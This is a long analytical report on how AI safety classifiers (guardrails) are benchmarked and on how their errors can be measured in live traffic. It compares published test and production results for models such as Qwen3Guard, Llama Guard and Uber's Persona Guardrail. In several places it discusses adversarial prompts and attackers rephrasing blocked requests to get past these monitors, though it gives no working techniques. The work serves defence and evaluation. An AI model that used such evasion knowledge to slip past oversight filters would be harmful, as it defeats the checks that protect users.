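Among all 14 models, Qwen3Guard ranks first by recall, second by F1, fifth by accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct) and eleventh by precision. ShieldGemma ranks first by precision and eleventh by recall. A maker can usually find a measure or test on which its model does well. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard. In the 14-model comparison, Granite Guardian ranks second by accuracy and fifth by recall.

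### Does recall matter most?

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a missed harmful message worse than a false alarm. This is clearly right for some products. If a chatbot for teenagers misses a message about suicide, someone may die, whereas a teenager whose harmless message is blocked can usually rephrase it. Artificial Analysis also recommends favouring recall for clinical tools and child safety, but advises the opposite for consumer chat and creative tools, where false alarms drive users away.

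The importance of recall is a judgement about priorities that the researchers made beforehand, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. The experiments count errors but don't measure their consequences.

Recall is also easy to maximise. A program that labelled every prompt unsafe would be unusable in a product, but it would rank first in this test, with a recall of 100%. It would rank seventh by F1, with 71%, because more than half of the prompts are unsafe.

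The drawback of high recall is much clearer with a more realistic mix of messages. If 100 of a product's 10,000 messages were harmful and the error rates in the table applied, Qwen3Guard would catch about 51 more harmful messages than Llama Guard 4 but wrongly flag about 3,460 more harmless ones. Qwen3Guard would be the better choice only if missing a harmful message were at least 68 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. If Llama Guard's false positive rate were the higher one in the paper's chart, missing a harmful message would still have to be about 38 times as bad.

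A hospital might accept either ratio, especially if flags went to a nurse instead of blocking the patient, but a furniture retailer almost certainly would not. Most companies would learn more by deciding what share of harmless messages they are willing to flag, adjusting each classifier's threshold to that rate, and then comparing recall. But the published ranking compares each model at only one setting. Harsh and colleagues themselves suggest that larger models may have done badly because their training favoured avoiding false alarms.

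### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

People who train classifiers have access to public test sets. The training data may include the test prompts, or very similar ones, and the classifier will then score higher on the test than it would on new messages.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025), a University of Nevada, Las Vegas study, compared ten open guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 created for the study. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2's fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

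These figures aren't directly comparable because about 500 of the familiar prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A classifier that rarely flags anything would therefore score much better on the familiar set. The last two columns below show results for the harmful prompts alone, calculated from the paper's totals. These are ranges because the paper doesn't report how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each model judged correctly.

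| Classifier | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, familiar | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did far worse on new prompts. Llama Guard 3's score fell by 26 points, but almost entirely because the mix of prompts was different, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Young therefore overstates the result in reporting that all the models got substantially worse on new prompts.

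The classifiers that scored best on public prompts fell the most on new ones, as one would expect if they had trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts may also be harder, since they were designed to get past guardrails. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove that the models saw the public prompts in training, and gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set. Whatever caused the drop, on this evidence a company can't assume that a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful prompts in a public collection will catch even half of new ones.

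### The same label can mean different things

Two classifiers may both return "unsafe" while applying different rules. White Circle's *CircleGuardBench* matches up the categories of several filters, and its single heading for violence covers three categories in Llama Guard and two in OpenAI's moderation service. A benchmark has to translate these categories into one set of labels, so some of the errors it counts are differences in policy.

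In the 14-model comparison, NVIDIA's Nemotron classifier caught 85% of the prompts labelled as profanity, and Llama Guard 4 caught 12%. Nemotron's list of harms includes profanity, but Llama Guard's standard list doesn't. Llama Guard caught 81% of the prompts labelled as violence, which its list does cover. Harsh and colleagues attribute the low scores on subtler categories to a reliance on keywords, but the missing category seems a more likely explanation for profanity, which is full of obvious keywords. A company that doesn't mind swearing would have no reason to count the missed profanity as errors.

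The definition of "unsafe" can change a classifier's test results even when its verdicts stay the same. Harsh and colleagues recalculated their scores with different cut-offs for the toxicity labels. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of prompts counted as unsafe from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 97% to 34%.

For classifiers that accept a custom policy, the score also depends on who wrote the policy. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, with explicit exceptions for news, fiction and education. Another tester's policy might produce quite different results with the same weights. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a stricter test in which the model receives several policies at once and must give the right verdict on every one. The larger version succeeded in 46.3% of cases and the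 smaller in 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking. One wrong verdict counts as a complete failure, which helps explain why the scores are below 50%, but the results still suggest that a company with many separate policies should test them together.

### Language and context

Mozilla.ai, the maker of any-guardrail, has looked at how guardrails judge chatbots' answers to asylum seekers. For *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani wrote 30 scenarios in English and translated them into Farsi. Three general-purpose models answered all 60, and three guardrails scored each answer against a detailed policy, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. The two versions of the policy had the same meaning, so the language should not have affected the scores.

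It made a large difference for one guardrail, Glider, whose score changed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 22 to 32 of the 60 answers, depending on which model had written them. A guardrail based on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano changed its pass-or-fail verdict for 10% to 21% of answers, averaged over three runs. The third guardrail, FlowJudge, changed its score by two points for at most 2 of the 60 answers.

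FlowJudge's consistency may reflect leniency rather than quality. Its average scores were up to 1.2 points higher than those of the Farsi-speaking researcher who rated the answers by hand, and a guardrail that approves nearly everything will be consistent in any language. Glider ran only once per answer, so some of the changes in its scores may be random. Even so, if a company tested Glider with an English policy and then translated the policy for its Farsi service, the filter could behave noticeably differently.

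The same study shows that whether advice is safe can depend on who receives it. Advising someone to contact their home country's embassy is harmless in most conversations, and a generic safety policy would allow it, but the same advice could lead to arrest or deportation for a person seeking asylum from that country's government. A guardrail can't catch this unless its policy covers the risk and the conversation reveals the user's situation.

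Some answers also can't be judged from the text alone, such as one that states a legal deadline. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a session at a June 2026 conference where 35 participants compared guardrails with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts of the two versions agreed 90% of the time, though both could be wrong about the same answer. In one case, a search revealed a factual error and lowered the verdict from a pass to borderline. Tool use depended on the model behind the guardrail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, and GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2.

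Results on multilingual benchmarks also vary widely. NVIDIA reports that its Nemotron 3.5 classifier's F1 scores on harmful prompts range from 0.72 to 0.97 across multilingual test sets. The human-written prompts in its training data were all in English, and NVIDIA used Google Translate to produce the text in other languages. The classifier may therefore be less reliable than in these tests when customers write in slang or mix two languages.

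### Specialised subjects and long conversations

A classifier that works well on social media posts may miss most violations in a regulated industry. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for five of the 19 guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested.

| Classifier | Private messages | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 51.0 | 88.0 | 47.8 |
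| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.7 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 11.7 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 | 56.6 |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 71.1 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 | 67.9 |

Llama Guard 4 does well on cybersecurity but catches only 3.8% of the violations based on the EU AI Act. This is partly due to another difference in policy, since Meta didn't train the classifier to enforce that law. A newer version can also be worse for a particular customer. Llama Guard 4 beats version 2 on private messages but trails it in the other four columns, so a bank that upgraded because of a general benchmark might lose some protection.

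Some of the better scores are also less impressive than they look. If half the examples in a domain are unsafe, a program that flags everything gets an F1 of about 67. Granite Guardian's 67.9 on the EU AI Act, the highest score in the comparison, is barely above that. The examples were also written by language models, so they may have fewer spelling mistakes, missing details and changes of subject than real messages.

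Kang and colleagues also found that guardrails were more reliable on conversations than on single requests, possibly because the extra context helps the classifier recognise a harmful aim. But these conversations were generated around a single rule, whereas a real customer may discuss deliveries for an hour before asking anything harmful. Harsh and colleagues, Artificial Analysis and Young all used single prompts, so their scores don't show how well guardrails handle long conversations. The first two also left out the main model's replies, so they didn't test output checks.

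### Changed settings and compressed copies

A company rarely runs a classifier exactly as the testers did, and even small changes can affect the results. When Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as safe instead of unsafe, the model fell from first place to tenth by recall.

The wording around the message can have a similar effect. Young ran five classifiers with seven instruction templates each. The accuracy of ShieldGemma's smallest version ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. Writing a custom template for Qwen3Guard is probably low-risk, but a developer who writes one for ShieldGemma should repeat the test with it.

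Nemotron 3.5 has an optional mode in which it reasons before giving a verdict. In NVIDIA's results, this mode raised the score on a policy for game developers from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered it on one for film producers from 0.86 to 0.73. A company would have to try both modes with its own policy to find out which is better.

Compressed copies are the least documented case. Their weights are less precise, which can change verdicts on borderline messages. NVIDIA's model page links to two compressed versions of Nemotron 3.5 but gives scores only for the original. Evidence is lacking on how compression affects a guardrail's error rates, although anyone with the weights and a test set could measure this.

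### What a test score can support

Two tests can give very different error rates for the same classifier. WildGuard caught similar shares of harmful prompts in Young's test (78%) and Harsh and colleagues' test (74%), but it wrongly flagged 8% of harmless prompts in the first and 33% in the second. Most of the harmless prompts in Young's test were ordinary requests to a chatbot. Those in Harsh and colleagues' test all came from a collection built to study toxic language, and some had scored just below the cut-off for "unsafe".

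Neither figure predicts results at a bank, whose customers write mostly about cards and mortgages. The bank's false positive rate could be lower than 8% or, if many customers ask about fraud, much higher. Even the ranking of two models can change from one test to another. ShieldGemma's 2-billion-parameter version was more accurate than the 9-billion one in Young's test (62.4% versus 54.7%), but had a lower F1 score in every domain that Kang and colleagues tested.

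Benchmarks are still useful for making a shortlist. Based on the finance results, the bank could reasonably drop ShieldGemma, which had an F1 of 1.9, and keep Granite Guardian and WildGuard. The gap between their scores of 90.4 and 86.5 is too small to choose between them, given how much scores vary with the policy and the test set. The bank should also check which versions the researchers used. The Granite Guardian model they tested has 3 billion parameters, while IBM's current version has 8 billion and may behave differently.

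The next step is to test the remaining candidates on the bank's own messages, in its own languages, using its own policy and thresholds and the exact copy of the weights it plans to deploy. NVIDIA likewise recommends further testing on data from the intended use. The bank would learn more about how many customer messages a guardrail would wrongly block by testing it on a few hundred labelled real ones than on another 79,331 public prompts.

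## How can errors be measured in live traffic?

A bank that tested a guardrail on a few hundred of its own messages would learn little about how many harmful messages the guardrail misses, because a sample that small may contain none. The problem remains after launch, when reviewers can read only a tiny part of the traffic.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its guardrail checks every message, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

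| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 flags are correct, so precision is 4.3%. For every correct flag there are about 22 false ones.

### Rare harm and low precision

Precision is low here mainly because harmful messages are rare. With the same recall and false positive rate, the guardrail would have far higher precision on a product with more harmful traffic.

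| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

This guardrail would therefore have a precision of 98% on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful. If only 0.1% of prompts were harmful, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for even half of its flags to be correct.

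Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than the guardrail's 98%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 6% of them toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, although it caught only a third of the toxic comments.

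Large platforms publish figures with the same gap. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports that eight social networks filed under EU rules for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for users' content and a recall of 0.15%. Five of the other seven reported recall of at least 87%, so YouTube may have calculated recall differently.

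### Why reviewing flags gives precision but not recall

Most companies start by reviewing flagged messages, since the guardrail has already picked them out. If reviewers read 1,000 random flags from the example, they would find about 43 harmful messages and could estimate precision at roughly 3% to 6%. They could also work out that the guardrail catches about 900 harmful messages a day.

Operators who review only the messages a guardrail flags wouldn't know how many it misses. Suppose it correctly flags 900 messages. If it misses 100, recall is 90%, and if it misses 8,100, recall is 10%. The flagged messages would look the same in both cases.

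The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". But recall can't be calculated from removed content alone, because it also depends on how much violating content was missed and stayed up.

In the example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain about one miss, and there is a 36% chance that it would contain none. A result of zero doesn't mean that the guardrail misses nothing. The usual 95% upper bound is 3 divided by the sample size:

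3 / 10,000 = 0.03% of unflagged messages

0.03% × 979,120 ≈ 294 misses a day

Recall could then be as low as 900 / (900 + 294), or 75%. Finding one miss wouldn't be much more informative, since the 95% interval for recall would run from 62% to almost 100%. Reading the messages at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours.

A precise estimate takes far more labels. Wei and colleagues calculate that reviewers need to label 95,941 random items to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value. Misses in the example make up only about 0.01% of unflagged messages, so the same precision would take roughly 940,000 labels. A company could accept less precision and read 10,000 unflagged messages a day for a month. It would find about 31 misses, enough to estimate recall at between 87% and 93%, but only as an average for the month.

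### Sampling near the threshold

Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort by reading more of the messages that the classifier almost flagged. They then have to correct for choosing those messages more often.

Suppose that 20,000 of the unflagged messages scored just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses. The other 959,120 scored lower and contain 20. Reviewers read 5,000 from each band. In the upper band they would find about 20 misses, and since they read one message in four, each stands for 4. In the lower band they read one message in 192, so any miss they found there would stand for 192. The estimate is:

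estimated misses = (4 × misses found in the upper band) + (192 × misses found in the lower band)

With 10,000 labels in total, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) falls from about 99 misses to about 64. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower band. On about nine days in ten, reviewers would find no misses in that band and would estimate about 80 in total, for a recall of 92%. On most other days they would find one and estimate about 272, for a recall of 77%. The method is right on average, but a company that ran it once would probably get a recall figure that was slightly too high.

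In Wei and colleagues' simulation, the best version of this approach, known as stratified sampling, saved up to half the labels. It saved 15% to 42% of the labels when they estimated how many personal attacks remained visible in six Reddit communities. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar result for paragraphs about wages, a much more common target, where sampling equally from ten score bands cut the spread of a recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

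Pinterest samples its live content every day, giving posts with more views and higher risk scores a greater chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using the risk scores increased the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, moderate use of the scores narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but relying on them much more heavily made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did. Heavy reliance leaves few low-risk posts in the sample, and each represents so many others that a single violation among them can greatly change the estimate.

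Choosing items by their risk of error may also not help if the risk scores are poor. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) found that this method did no better than random sampling on a small breast cancer dataset. Dividing the items into groups first, and then favouring risky items within each group, was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

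Reweighting removes the bias only if every message has some chance of selection. A team that reads only near-misses will never find a harmful message that the classifier scored as clearly safe, such as one written in a slang or code the classifier never learned. In the example, the team could find at most 80 of the 100 misses.

### Comparing two classifiers

A second classifier can help reviewers find messages that the first one missed. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would flag 90 of the 100 misses among the 979,120 unflagged messages, along with about 19,580 harmless messages. Reviewers who read everything it flagged would find those 90 misses, whereas the same number of randomly chosen unflagged messages would contain about 2.

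Two classifiers trained on similar public data will probably miss many of the same messages, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the second classifier flagged only 30 of the guardrail's 100 misses, reviewers using this comparison would estimate recall at 97%. The bias is always towards overestimating the guardrail's recall, because reviewers never see the harmful messages that both classifiers pass.

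The ride-hailing company Uber partly corrects for this in *Persona Guardrail*. A stronger model judges each sampled message without access to the guardrail's verdict, and people then review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. Uber doesn't count a disagreement as an error until someone has reviewed it. The sample of agreements is essential, but as with any random sample of unflagged messages, even 10,000 of them might contain no misses.

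### Running the guardrail without blocking

Blocking a request changes the traffic that follows. A customer whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it or leave, and an attacker may send five new versions of a blocked request. If the guardrail catches all five, its measured recall rises even though the guardrail itself hasn't improved.

In shadow mode, the guardrail checks real messages and records its verdicts but blocks nothing. Reviewers can then read the rest of each conversation and see whether the main model refused a flagged request or gave a harmful reply. Uber first runs new policies in shadow mode on sampled traffic, then lets them block in a limited rollout before making them fully active.

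Shadow mode doesn't label any messages, so reviewers still need one of the sampling methods. Its results may also be too favourable, because people have no reason to look for ways around a filter that never blocks them. Recall will probably fall once blocking begins and attackers adapt.

Running a new guardrail in shadow mode also exposes users to whatever it would have stopped. A company can reduce that risk by keeping its old guardrail active during the trial. But if the old guardrail blocks a message before the main model replies, a new guardrail that checks replies has nothing to examine, and the trial leaves out some of the most dangerous conversations.

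### Learning from user appeals

Appeals can reveal false positives with little extra work, since the user identifies the message and explains why it was harmless. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems by February 2026, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users choose which decisions to contest, so this reversal rate can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

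The success rate of appeals can understate or overstate the share of blocks that were wrong. Suppose that users appeal 400 of the example's 19,980 wrongly blocked messages and 90 of the 900 rightly blocked ones. Reviewers who judged every appeal correctly would uphold 82% of them, although 96% of the blocks were wrong. If only people with strong cases appealed, the success rate could be much higher than the share of blocks that were wrong. Most chatbot users whose messages are blocked probably rephrase them instead of appealing, and some products don't have an appeal button.

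Appeals reveal much less about misses. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, also accepts disputes about harmful posts that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). That works on social media because other people can see the post. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the only person who sees a miss is often the one who wanted the harmful answer. Even on Pinterest, where content is public, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between user reports and the measured prevalence of violations.

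### What 29 drafts can establish

Companies often start with a small labelled test instead of a sample of live traffic. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that checks automatically drafted emails for personal data and forbidden promises. On 29 labelled drafts, the guardrail caught 11 of 16 harmful drafts (a recall of 0.688) and wrongly blocked 4 of 13 harmless ones (a false positive rate of 0.308). Its precision was 0.733.

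| Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 11 of 16 | 69% | 44% to 86% |
| Precision | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48% to 89% |
| False positive rate | 4 of 13 | 31% | 13% to 58% |

On this evidence, the guardrail might catch fewer than half of such harmful drafts or more than five in six. If it had missed one more harmful draft, measured recall would have been six points lower.

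The intervals account for chance but not for how Grynets and colleagues chose the drafts. They included ten clear violations and eight clean drafts, and wrote the rest to get past the guardrail's known patterns. They caution that error rates on real traffic could be quite different. More than half of these drafts were harmful, and precision would be lower if harm were rarer. If only 0.1% of drafts were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.2%.

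The test is more useful for finding out why the guardrail fails. The guardrail missed a bank account number in lower-case letters and a card number with dots between the digits. It also flagged a 16-digit order reference as a card number. A developer can fix these problems without knowing how common they are, but needs a sample of real emails to tell whether the fixes matter.

### When the labels are wrong

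All these methods rely on someone correctly deciding whether a message is harmful. When harm is rare, even a very careful labeller can ruin the estimate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items are harmful, a labeller who wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless items as harmful will produce about as many false positives as true positives.

The effect is worse among unflagged messages. In the example's random sample of 10,000, that labeller would report about 11 misses, only one of which would be real. Recall would appear to be below 50% instead of 90%.

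If the labeller's own error rates are known, a standard formula can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − labeller's false positive rate) / (labeller's recall − labeller's false positive rate)

If a labeller has perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.100%, a measured rate of 0.110% implies a true rate of 0.010%. But if the labeller's false positive rate were 0.105%, the true rate would be 0.005%. For such rare misses, having experts reread every message that the first labeller marks as harmful is safer. Here they would reread 11 messages, but they would not see any real misses that the first labeller overlooked.

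People also disagree about what is harmful. At least ten people had rated each comment that Wei and colleagues used, and a comment counted as toxic if half of its raters said it was. A stricter rule would have changed the filter's recall, much as different toxicity cut-offs changed the scores in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark.

High overall agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. If two reviewers read the same 10,000 messages and each marks ten as harmful, with no overlap, they still agree on 99.8% of the messages. A company should report how often reviewers agree on messages that at least one of them marked as harmful, which is 0% in this example.

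Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labelling, and Dobi and colleagues report that this cut costs by more than 90%. Wei and colleagues argue that relying only on a classifier for labels introduces bias, because its errors become part of the estimate. To address this, Pinterest has people check a random part of each sample, drawn by the same method. This is a reasonable compromise for guardrails, as long as the labelling model isn't closely related to the classifier it judges.

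### What recall leaves out

Recall leaves out messages that never reach the guardrail and those that arrive while it is down. If harm is equally common in all of this traffic, and the guardrail blocks whatever it flags but lets messages through when it fails, then:

share of harmful traffic stopped = coverage × availability × recall

Availability is the share of messages sent to the guardrail for which it returns a verdict. With 60% coverage, 99% availability and 90% recall, the guardrail would catch 0.6 × 0.99 × 0.9, or 53%, of harmful messages. About 465 of the example's 1,000 harmful messages a day would go undetected.

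Coverage makes the largest difference here, and harmful messages may well be more common in some channels than in others. If the unchecked 40% of messages came from a phone app that received 60% of the harmful ones, the guardrail would stop only 36% of all harmful messages. Reviewers therefore need to sample the unchecked channels too.

A company can also choose to block everything during an outage. In the example, with 60% coverage, this would stop about 6 more harmful messages a day and block nearly 6,000 harmless ones. That looks like a poor trade for a furniture retailer, but blocking everything would make more sense if an attacker could cause an outage or wait for one. The authorisation step in Grynets and colleagues' email system blocks by default when a component it depends on fails, but it doesn't save that decision, so a brief outage can't cause a permanent refusal.

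Messages that are too long for the classifier need a rule as well. Uber's guardrail rejects them unchecked, and they make up 2.1% of its production traffic. In a product with a million messages a day, that would be 21,000 rejections, more than all the false flags in the example. A company that calculated its false positive rate only from the classifier's outputs would leave out these rejections.

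### When the traffic changes

An estimate of recall describes the messages people sent during the sampling period. If prevalence in the example doubled to 0.2% while the guardrail's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 4.3% to 8.3%. A dashboard that tracked only precision would show an improvement, even though misses had doubled to 200 a day.

The measuring method can also change over time. Pinterest records each version of its policies and labelling instructions, and periodically relabels older samples to compare them with new ones. Dobi and colleagues report that changes in topics and labelling quality often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does. When they do, reading more messages won't make the trend much clearer.

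*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a procedure for safety classifiers whose traffic has changed. When a monitor raises an alarm, the company records the new mix of messages and labels a fresh sample with the same mix. It uses part of the sample to adjust the guardrail and a separate part to test it. The company accepts the update only if recall and wrongful blocking stay within set limits of their earlier values. If no update passes, it labels more messages up to a fixed budget, and retrains the classifier only if that fails.

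Keeping the test messages separate is sensible, because otherwise the guardrail could pass by fitting the messages it had just learned from. But the procedure depends on the alarm, and a small new attack may not set it off. In the example, fifty extra harmful messages a day, all missed, would lower recall from 90% to 86% while making up only 0.005% of the traffic.

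## What results from production have been published?

Few companies publish error rates from live guardrails, and the published reports leave out much of what a reader would need to check those rates. Uber's *Persona Guardrail* gives rates for both wrongful blocks and misses. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of detectors that IBM has used internally since late 2023. *FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a filter in a medical chat service, and *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Singapore government's classifier. Other reports may exist.

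| Guardrail | Open parts | Traffic | Who judged the verdicts | Published field errors | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Guardrail | Weights of the underlying model | Not given | A stronger model, then reviewers | False blocks below 1%, false passes below 2% | Sample size, period, denominators |
| OneShield, inside IBM | One detector, for hate and abuse | Thousands of requests a day | Not given | None | All error rates |
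| OneShield, on InstructLab | The same detector | Over 1,200 submissions | About ten reviewers confirmed flags | Precision of 30–38% for self-harm | Rejected flags, overall misses |
| FLAME | Published method | Not given | Apparently users, through reports | Sessions with false alarms at 1.8 times the per-message rate | Misses, number of sessions |
| LionGuard 2 | Classifier weights | Not given | Not given | None | All error rates |

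### Uber's two percentages

Uber's Persona Guardrail checks whether a message fits an agent's job. It is meant to stop a ride-booking assistant from giving medical advice or following an attacker's instructions. It runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight general-purpose model from Alibaba, and Uber gives the model lists of permitted and forbidden requests for each agent. Uber withholds its production prompt, so outsiders can't rebuild the guardrail exactly.

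Uber reports that in production, false blocks stay under 1% and false passes under 2% for a range of agents. It doesn't publish its traffic volume, how many messages its reviewers labelled to estimate these rates, or over what period. In a load test, one processor handled up to 50 requests a second, or 4.3 million a day, but this measures capacity rather than actual traffic.

The false-pass rate of below 2% is hard to interpret without its denominator. In its benchmark, Uber divides misses by the number of messages that the guardrail should have blocked. If it did the same in production, the guardrail catches more than 98% of those messages. If it divided by all messages instead, a guardrail that never blocked anything would also have a false-pass rate below 2% on a product where fewer than 2% of messages need blocking.

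Uber's offline tests support the first percentage better than the second. The deployed model approved 99% to 100% of legitimate queries in three sets chosen to represent production traffic, which fits a false-block rate below 1%. But it approved 5% of out-of-scope queries and 15% of adversarial ones. The second percentage may differ from these results because live attacks are easier to spot than test attacks, because Uber has improved its lists since the tests, or because the two figures have different denominators.

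The false-block rate probably also excludes messages rejected for length, which made up 2.1% of traffic. If half of those messages were legitimate, they alone would push the rate above 1%.

### OneShield's precision on real submissions

OneShield typically handles thousands of requests a day inside IBM, from both people and automated programs. IBM had logged more than 156 million prompts and replies, but DeLuca and colleagues publish no error rates for this traffic. IBM used some of the logged entries to improve its self-harm detector. An early version, trained on Reddit posts, flagged entries in the logs, and people separated the correct flags from the false ones. The wrongly flagged entries became training examples for a new "neutral" category.

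The public results come from InstructLab, an open-source project by IBM and Red Hat in which volunteers submit examples for training language models. OneShield ran as a bot that flagged possible violations of the project's code of conduct and held each flagged submission until a person had checked it. Reviewers confirmed the bot's flags on 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions, or about 100. DeLuca and colleagues don't report how many flags the reviewers rejected, so the bot's overall precision is unknown.

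They do give separate results for the self-harm detector. Each submission contains background text, questions and answers.

| Text checked | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 96% | 97% | 2.00% |
| Submitted background text | 38% | 100% | 0.24% |
| Submitted questions | 30% | 100% | 0.32% |
| Submitted answers | 35% | 100% | 0.18% |

Precision fell by more than half because self-harm was rare in the submitted items, even though the false positive rate was much lower than in the test. These figures imply that only 0.10% to 0.14% of the items involved self-harm. This is the clearest published example of a classifier with excellent test results raising mostly false alarms on real text.

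The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because it may rest on as few as 17 self-harm items. The smallest whole numbers that fit the precision figures are 3 correct flags out of 8, 8 out of 27 and 6 out of 17, which add up to 17 correct flags. A detector that caught all 17 items could still have a true recall as low as about 84%. DeLuca and colleagues also don't explain who labelled the items. If reviewers read only what the detector had flagged, recall would automatically be 100%.

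IBM trained the self-harm detector for its own use, so these results don't measure an open-source classifier. OneShield's open detector, granite-guardian-hap-125m, has no separate field results.

### False alarms per conversation

FLAME blocks messages that contain any of roughly 100,000 banned words and phrases. Its developers built the list for a service that gives medical advice, so it covers topics unrelated to medicine, such as cooking, as well as dangerous ones. After launch, the share of chat sessions reported to contain a false positive was about 1.8 times the false positive rate for single messages.

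A user who sends several messages has several chances of being wrongly blocked. If errors were independent, the probability of at least one in a session would be:

1 − (1 − false positive rate)^(number of checks)

If each check has a 1% false positive rate, a session with five checks has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking the replies as well as the user's messages doubles the number of checks to ten and raises that chance to nearly 10%.

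The actual increase was far smaller than five- or tenfold. Bakulin and colleagues attribute this to users mostly staying on safe subjects. Errors may also cluster, since a patient who asks about alcohol could trigger the same banned phrase repeatedly. And some users surely don't report false alarms. Still, a company that advertises a 1% false positive rate per message should expect more than 1% of its customers to encounter a false positive. The same caution applies to Uber, which checks both sides of the conversation.

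### Missing results for well-known classifiers

Tan and colleagues report that LionGuard 2 runs on AI Guardian, a Singapore government platform, where any text service that needs local safeguards can use it. Its classifier weights are open, but a closed OpenAI model must first convert the text into numbers. A government team that downloaded the weights would therefore still depend on OpenAI, and might have to retrain the classifier if OpenAI changed that model.

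The published scores all come from test sets. Tan and colleagues describe the deployment as "demonstrating practical efficacy at scale", but it shows only that the government uses the classifier, not how often the classifier is right. They planned to monitor its performance continuously, which could eventually show how accurate it is in production.

We found no published field error rate for Llama Guard, although five platforms name it in their documentation. The production reports described here also give none for gpt-oss-safeguard or the larger Granite Guardian models, although such results may exist elsewhere.

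### Tests on recorded conversations

Some researchers test guardrails on real conversations recorded by another service. These conversations include the slang, typing errors and odd requests that invented prompts often lack. But the users were using a different product, and they can't rephrase a message when the guardrail being tested blocks it.

ToxicChat, one of the collections that Artificial Analysis used, has about 356 toxic messages among its 5,083. That is enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within about 4 points. A company whose traffic was 0.1% harmful would have to collect about 356,000 messages to get as many examples. But precision measured on ToxicChat would overstate the precision that company would see, because toxic messages are about 70 times as common in ToxicChat as in its traffic.

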